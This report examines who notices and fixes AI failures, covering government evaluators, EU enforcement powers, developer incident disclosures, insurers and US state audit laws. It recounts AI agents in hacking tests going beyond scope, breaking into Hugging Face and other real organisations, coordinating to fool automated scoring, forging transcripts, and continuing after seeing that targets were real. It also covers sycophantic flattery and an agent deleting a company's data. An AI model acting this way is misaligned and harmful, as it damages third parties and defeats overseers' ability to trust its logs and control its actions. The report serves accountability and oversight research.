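According to the table, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these rates aren't reliable. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left online. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. The runs therefore influenced each other, and a fresh set might give very different numbers.

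AISI's choices also contributed. It had switched off the cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It hadn't told them what they mustn't do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within bounds, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

The AISI case seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, since the report also embarrasses AISI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected such a stunt. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of finding out.

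AISI also had a warning from its own research. On 21 July it had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its hacking tests by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

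Private testers made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported same-day disclosures by two testers, the second of which was Irregular, a security company. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same address as the fictional target. Anthropic traced four other incidents to one outside partner's tests, which were also accidentally connected to the internet.

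The developers' published responses were mostly about testing. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on internet access and has testers report incidents. It had reason to review incident reporting, because AISI told it about the July incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour. Neither statement describes a fix to the model in response to AISI's findings.

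AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, added checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and started searching past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident.

### Two pictures of GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, testing GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers off. The model carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

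Some of those attacks may have come from unclear instructions. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But even when AISI specified that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others. The two older models never asked for permission.

OpenAI's own tests had made Astra look safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73 in a simulation with 54,218 tasks.

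Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in an office and worse when it has a difficult hacking task and no filters. OpenAI already knew that Astra was a strong hacker, since the company reports a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software weaknesses. AISI added the less obvious finding that, in one situation, the newer model was more likely than the older one to exceed its instructions.

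AISI said that information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing Astra, much as leads helped Gujarat's pollution inspectors. But following leads doesn't uncover failures that nobody has seen before, and AISI calls finding such failures an urgent and open problem.

The main weakness of the September result is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. In April, AISI had found that an agent in one of its isolated test environments could work out the institute's name and who was operating it. A model that notices a simulation might attack more freely because nothing is real, or behave better because someone is watching, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

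AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and suggests that isolation and monitoring may also be needed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI changed Astra because of this finding. AISI's December result for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't settle whether the tendency persisted, because Zero Energy measured the model's ability to break in, not whether it respects limits.

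### A flaw that OpenAI could patch

CAISI's best-documented success came in July 2025, when its staff looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that they found two new ones. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

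CAISI first thought the product's other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. It then combined the weaknesses with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Specialists in only cyber security or only AI might have missed it. OpenAI presents the work as an example of rapid feedback that helps it repair vulnerabilities.

CAISI needed no legal power here because OpenAI had its own reasons to act. The flaw endangered paying customers, and developers can usually patch software flaws. A model's tendency to exceed instructions is harder to remove, and fixing it may take time or make the model less useful. The public account comes from OpenAI, so it shows how the arrangement works when both sides are willing to discuss the result.

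### What Europe can demand

The European Commission has more power over developers that don't want to cooperate. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €50bn could be fined up to €1.5bn.

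The AI Office exercises these powers for the Commission. It normally starts by requesting documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act allows it to request access to the model, including the source code, for this evaluation.

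The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

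The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October, a Swiss agency report on cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them and linked the requests to the hacking incidents during tests.

It isn't clear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq describes information requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled these first ones "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company whose AI system the Office supervises directly need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. A request by formal decision carries wider penalties. If the same distinction applies to models, the first requests put less pressure on developers than a formal decision would have.

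By early December the AI Office did not appear to have fined a model provider, restricted a model or ordered an evaluation under its new powers. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, giving the Office a new enforcement duty that it shares with national authorities. The Commission sent information requests to Google, Apple and Meta that day under the Digital Services Act rather than the Office's new powers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

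Four months may be too short to judge a regulator that has to follow legal procedure. Its capacity is a more lasting concern. Legal access to a model is of limited use without people who can design a test, and a single range took AISI five months. A reluctant developer might also supply only what the law requires and not help the regulator use it. AISI, by contrast, gets some of its best evidence because developers agree to switch off their filters.

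### Who wants a government evaluator to look

In the earlier economic model, a party checks more when it bears more of the harm, and a government evaluator bears almost none. If AISI overlooks a flaw that costs British companies £1bn, its budget doesn't shrink by £1bn. Its staff may care a great deal about preventing harm, but their effort depends on professional pride, public duty and what their superiors reward.

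In the July incident, for example, the people the agent targeted faced the risk from AISI's outdated judgement about internet access, while AISI mainly risked its reputation. AISI responded by disclosing its mistakes and planning an outside review. This response works as a safeguard as long as the evaluator is free to publish, and CAISI isn't. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. In May, the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

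Government evaluators also have a conflict of interest because they depend on developers for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may get less access to its next model, so it has reason to soften its findings. AISI's record doesn't suggest that it has done so. It named both companies in its August report on the July incident, and it published the Astra result although OpenAI had described the model as safer than its predecessor. OpenAI thanked AISI in its statement on the July incident and said it looked forward to working with it again. Influence would be harder to detect if an evaluator decided not to run a test because a developer disliked it.

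AISI also has partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. These give it expertise and access that it couldn't easily get otherwise, but they give AISI more reason to preserve the relationships. The EU's legal powers partly address this problem, since a developer can't simply end its relationship with the EU after a bad report.

Government evaluators also depend on AI companies for staff, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety at CAISI, used to run alignment work at OpenAI. Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic when he became CAISI's director in April 2026, and he gave up Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House removed him after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

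Giving up equity removes an obvious financial conflict, though not old friendships or the prospect of returning to industry. Burns gave up his equity and was still removed, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If that is right, both CAISI's political superiors and the companies it tests were a threat to its independence.

This is a principal-agent problem with several layers. The public relies on ministers, who rely on an agency, which relies on its testers. The testers may do honest work that somebody above them ignores, as seems to have happened with the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Political pressure can also make a government too harsh on a company it dislikes or too lenient on one it wants to help, and in both cases the test results matter less than they should.

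Governments also want their AI industries to grow. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth", and CAISI is industry's main contact in government for testing. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department for this reason. A bill to put CAISI's role into law would better protect it from a hostile administration, but wouldn't oblige anyone to follow its advice.

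In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. She can therefore take her findings directly to the prime minister, but she also serves a government with other aims for the technology. AISI has also helped study how much AI raises workers' productivity. Neither her dual role nor this research is evidence that AISI has held back a bad result.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for AI, told reporters that companies shouldn't put their own systems on the market if they consider them very dangerous. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses in the same summer that the AI Office gained its powers over models.

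A second public evaluator could reveal some findings that these pressures suppress, because two governments are less likely than one to want the same finding buried. AISI and CAISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and in July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But they still depend on many of the same developers for access, and a joint report on a Chinese model tests their independence less than one on an American model would.

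### What the public record leaves out

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders know the results of only some of them. In the rest, it may have found serious faults that developers quietly repaired, or it may have found very little, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. AISI has more money and staff, so it may well find more. But developers write those reports and choose what to include, and some of CAISI's tests concern classified matters, so the comparison is better evidence of what gets made public than of which evaluator is more skilled.

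Published findings also cover a narrow set of situations. Developers choose which models to submit early and how long the evaluator has them. Many of AISI's most striking numbers come from hacking tasks run with the usual filters off, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent will delete a customer's database in ordinary use.

To learn about real failures, an evaluator would need developers' logs or a steady supply of reports from deployers. The EU has made a start by requiring developers to report incidents to its AI Office immediately. If the Office shared what it learnt with other evaluators, they could use real failures to decide what to test next, as AISI did with Astra.

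## Who noticed AI failures first and who corrected them

Public accounts of a few AI failures from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show who noticed the problem, how long that took and who fixed it. The failures range from a chatbot that flattered its users to agents that broke into other companies' computers during tests. Most of the accounts come from the companies involved, which had reason to present their own conduct favorably.

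| Failure | Who noticed first | How long after it began | Who bore the harm | Who heard next, and when | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | Some OpenAI testers, who had vague doubts | Before launch; OpenAI recognised the fault three days after launch | ChatGPT users | The public; OpenAI's full account came on 2 May | OpenAI |
| PocketOS data loss, 24 April 2026 | PocketOS | Minutes | PocketOS and its rental firms | Railway, within ten minutes | Railway |
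| Breach of Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier signs | Within five days | Hugging Face | The police and the public, by 16 July | Hugging Face on its own servers, OpenAI on its agents |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Three outside organisations | Anthropic began contacting the victims on 27 July | Anthropic and its contractor on the tests, the victims on their own systems |
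| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, in its own tests | Before release | No customers, since OpenAI held it back | The public, in September | OpenAI, by shelving the model |

The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can notice a problem and release the model anyway. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against good scores, and it launched the update.

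*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how users complained that the model was too eager to please. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had agreed. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

The trial users were a poor check because they preferred the faulty version. OpenAI had also added similar feedback, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the model's training, and it thinks this made the flattery worse. A deployer that judges a system by how much its staff like it could make the same mistake. OpenAI has since said it will let testers' doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good.

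The failure at PocketOS was obvious without a test. Crane, the founder, contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion. The chief executive replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, Crane had gone back to a three-month-old copy, and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

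Railway already had a safeguard that would have saved the deleted data. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately erased data deleted through the interface the agent used, until it changed that interface after the incident. Railway could have found this gap with one trial deletion, without knowing anything about AI.

### A breach that the victim noticed

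The July break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual filters and placed them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. They found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

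Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the crime. In it, the company also promises that a serious alert will reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack ran over a weekend, so an alert may have waited until someone returned to work.

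The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions and could tell that an AI system had carried them out, but it didn't know which model it was or whose. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their filters didn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers.

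OpenAI had evidence much earlier. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What Hugging Face could see | What OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A repository that agents had created with users' leaked credentials | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Nothing | A security alert, which staff traced to a hacking test |
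| 5 July | Nothing | Signs that someone had taken control of an internal software store |
| 11 to 13 July | An intruder on its servers | Records of the agents' messages and reasoning |
| 16 July | Thousands of actions by an unidentified AI system | Hugging Face's public statement |
| 20 July | Credentials and a server name that matched OpenAI's | Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files |

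On 27 June the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found the break-in at the software store, took the store offline and removed the agents' access. The hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The company as a whole therefore had the information it needed roughly six weeks before the breach. If it had stopped the tests in June and worked out what the agents were doing, Hugging Face would probably not have been breached.

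Even Hugging Face's public statement didn't immediately lead OpenAI to its own agents. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research network prompted another investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

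Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. From 13 July the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

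Only OpenAI could look for the cause in the model's training. It found that during one training run agents had increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools were missing or broken, and that some had earned rewards for it. It also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. A victim could not have learned any of this, even with perfect records of the attack.

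OpenAI also reports that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If so, customers were much safer than Hugging Face, which had neither that protection nor a contract with OpenAI under which it could have asked about the tests.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.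 Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. The extra time changed their findings considerably. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected as related to the intrusion, and later received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, they sampled 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. This check is a good way to catch a developer that leaves out awkward transcripts, although here OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

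The records weren't fully reliable. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. A developer with sole access to its logs could therefore also be misled by them.

The material was far too long for three people to read, so they analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They say it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have deliberately misled them without their noticing. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is nearly as much as the $500,000 estimated earlier for an insurer's whole review, and it paid for six days on one incident.

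The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, how it investigated the breach or whether its planned repairs would work, and they didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. The dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed each warning therefore come only from OpenAI. They may well be accurate, since the account is embarrassing to the company. False dates would also be risky, because several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

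OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, but the investigators could say whether it had cut anything important. The one removal they noted was some background on how the main model was trained and used. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have more freedom, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. With those powers, an outsider could check the developer's explanation of the cause as well as its account of events.

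### Breaches that only the developer found

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents in six of the runs.

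The tests belonged to Irregular, the security contractor, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. When the models came across real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
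- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the test.

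Anthropic notified Irregular and all three organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. They had lost credentials or data, but had no missing database or crashed server to alert them. Like Hugging Face, they had never agreed to take part in a test.

Others had seen parts of what happened. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but could hardly have known that an Anthropic test was behind it. The research model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the target was real. Anthropic had the transcripts of all six runs and acknowledges that either it or Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Live monitoring would also have helped.

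Random sampling would almost certainly have missed these breaches. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Someone who knew what to look for had to search the complete record to find them. A deployer, an insurer or a government evaluator with a normal account could not have found them.

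But the search found all three incidents in only two days, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had the access and the skill throughout, but not enough reason to look before July. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI's case prompted the review. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, since a routine audit might have found them later, but Anthropic's systems caught none of them in the first three months.

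OpenAI's disclosure therefore worked like the shared flaw reports in the economic model, where one firm's finding helps all the others. Irregular also ran the tests behind the Meta and Google cases, so one contractor's mistakes had affected several rival developers, none of which could see the others' transcripts. Axios reported that Meta, like Anthropic, spoke publicly about its models' hacking only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. An earlier report from any of these developers could have led the others to check.

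Anthropic also chose the first public explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, which implied that the main fix was better test environments. In a later assessment, however, Anthropic said that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. An outside investigator might have reached that diagnosis sooner, or disagreed with it. Anthropic has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that the model can't solve within the rules.

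### How quickly the victims heard

Those who find a failure don't always tell the people affected straight away. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic waited from Friday to Monday. The longest gap was in Australia, where the intrusion into a Medicare portal happened on 18 June 2026 and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

These delays matter because victims can often protect themselves once they know. They can change a stolen password in minutes, but an intruder can keep using it until they do. A finder that is also responsible for the intrusion has reason to investigate fully, consult lawyers and prepare a statement before it tells the victim. Some of that time is necessary, since Anthropic had to work out whose systems its models had entered, but each extra day harms the victim more than the finder.

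### Where insurers come in

In the published accounts, no insurer was the first to notice any of the failures in the table. Crane mentions calling lawyers but not an insurer. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and didn't say in its disclosure whether an insurer was involved. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked couldn't have made an insurance claim before July, because those the company was able to contact didn't know anything had happened.

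An insurer normally learns of a loss from its client, so it would rarely be the first to notice an AI failure. It might never learn of a loss like PocketOS's. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) casts doubt on whether a cyber policy would cover such a loss, and a client that expects no payment has little reason to report it.

Insurers may still find errors that the public never hears about, because claims files are usually private. If an insurer noticed before selling a policy that a client's AI agent could delete its own backups, and the client fixed the problem, there would be no accident and probably no news story. Insurers may also see patterns across many small claims. To measure how much insurers find, researchers would need their records of the faults they found before any loss, how often clients repaired them, and what happened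 to clients who didn't.

### What a list of known failures leaves out

The list is short, and several of its cases aren't independent. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened in the same kind of test, and the disclosure of one led to the discovery of the other. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly notes that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The disclosures also drew attention to hacking tests. Companies that look for break-ins will find them, but an assistant that gives slightly wrong medical advice for a year may never prompt an incident report.

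The public record can also badly misrepresent who finds most failures. Suppose that in one year developers notice 60 AI failures but publish only six, while victims notice 20 others and publish ten. Developers then account for just 38% of the 16 published cases, although they found 75% of the 80 failures noticed. If victims were too embarrassed to speak and developers published freely, the record would overstate the developers' share instead. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and it probably differs between kinds of failure. A company has to say something when customers can see that its service is down, but it can often keep quiet about a problem it finds in its own test records.

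Errors that developers catch before release are especially likely to be missing from the public record. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public because people were expecting the model. A developer that finds a similar fault in an unannounced model can retrain it without telling anyone, so good internal checking leaves little public evidence.

When a developer reports its own failure, the reason may be careful checking or simply that nobody else could look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of it on 14 August from Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, but outsiders couldn't have found the gap because they had no record of whether the filters were running. The discovery is therefore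 weak evidence about whether Anthropic looks harder than an outsider would.

Outsiders with the same records as a developer could check whether it missed any failures. This would help separate how carefully the developer searched from the advantage of having the records. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing such a review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models. If METR found nothing new in the 141,006 runs, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had searched them properly once it started, but it wouldn't explain why nobody had searched them in April.

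## Laws and proposals that assign the duty to verify

In April 2026, when Anthropic's models first broke into other companies' systems, no US state required an outsider to audit a frontier developer's safety work. Illinois has since passed a law that will make large developers hire auditors, and other governments have adopted or proposed similar or different schemes. How much each scheme can find and correct depends on who chooses the verifier, who pays it, what it may see, who receives its findings and what happens after a failure.

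### Illinois, California and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires them to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

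CSIS writes that New York also requires audits, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists them as a requirement that only Illinois has, not California or New York. Developers in those two states, then, mostly report on themselves.

Akerman, a law firm, describes the Illinois audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. On that description, a developer with weak protocols could pass by following them. If its protocol calls for 1,000 test sessions before release, the auditor can confirm that the company ran them. But those sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing the deletion fault that occurs in one in 10,000 sessions.

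The bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting and publishing the results. But CSIS objects that Illinois doesn't license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach any legal consequence to what they find, so developers could pick agreeable reviewers and file the paperwork. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper and has an interest in this criticism. Evidence from other industries on auditors hired by the firms they audit still supports the criticism.

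Illinois developers must also tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that the agency will receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. Outsiders can't query those models, so even a summary written by the developer gives the state new information.

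### Voluntary certificates in Connecticut and California

Connecticut will pilot independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that Fathom promotes, from July 2027. A law signed in June 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department license up to five of them for the pilot. According to CSIS, the state will decide which harms a system must avoid, and the IVOs will write the technical criteria and check whether a particular deployment meets them.

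Participation is voluntary. A company that takes part and passes gets a certificate that carries defined weight as evidence if someone later sues over the system. Because the pilot covers deployments, an IVO could in principle catch the kind of mistake that hurt PocketOS, such as storing backups next to live data. It is less suited to finding a flaw in the underlying model, which the deployer can't open for inspection.

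California has passed two laws on AI auditors. An Assembly committee approved the first, SB 813, on 1 July, and the governor signed it on 9 September, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Weil (2026) wrote in late July, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that the bill had failed, but it was still pending at the time.

By then, amendments had greatly weakened California's SB 813. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) describes an earlier version in which the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Weil, who seems to have had that version in mind, says certification would have protected developers from some lawsuits. By June 2026 the bill instead created a state commission to write safety standards. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the lawsuit protection nor the commission.

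The remaining scheme is voluntary and run by the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. The company under assessment may pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law gives the IVO no right of access. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found in any system. A failed assessment creates no liability by itself, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

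The rule on fees stops a developer from making payment depend on passing, but it doesn't prevent the developer from hiring a more lenient independent verification organization (IVO) the following year.

The second law, AB 1405, governs the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or carry out audits of compliance with the state's AI laws, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must turn down work where a financial or business tie would be expected to impair their judgment.

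Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

### Promises in Europe and the United States

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to test those models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. The signatories choose the evaluators and send any resulting reports to the AI Office, which can fine developers that break the Act.

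The code makes exceptions for models that are about as safe as one already assessed and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal as long as so few organisations can do this work.

In the United States, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. By November both developers had chosen and named their evaluators (described in the first section), but nobody is required to act on the evaluators' findings.

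Later in September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Anthropic wants the law to require every developer of advanced models to engage an independent evaluator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the framework, published in June, in which the company proposed this. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and could question the developer. It would then publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise criticise freely.

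Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay that month, calling for the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Anthropic already has an evaluator programme, so a legal requirement would cost it less than rivals that have no such programme. The proposal is still stricter than anything an American state has enacted.

| Scheme | Who must take part | Who chooses the verifier | What the result changes |
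|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The developer | No legal consequence, according to its critics |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | The company seeking a certificate | A certificate carries weight in court |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company seeking an assessment | A court may consider the audit |
| EU code | Developers that sign | The developer | The AI Office can take it into account |
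| Embedded evaluators | Developers that volunteer | The developer | The evaluator can publish its criticism |

### The case for licensed verifiers

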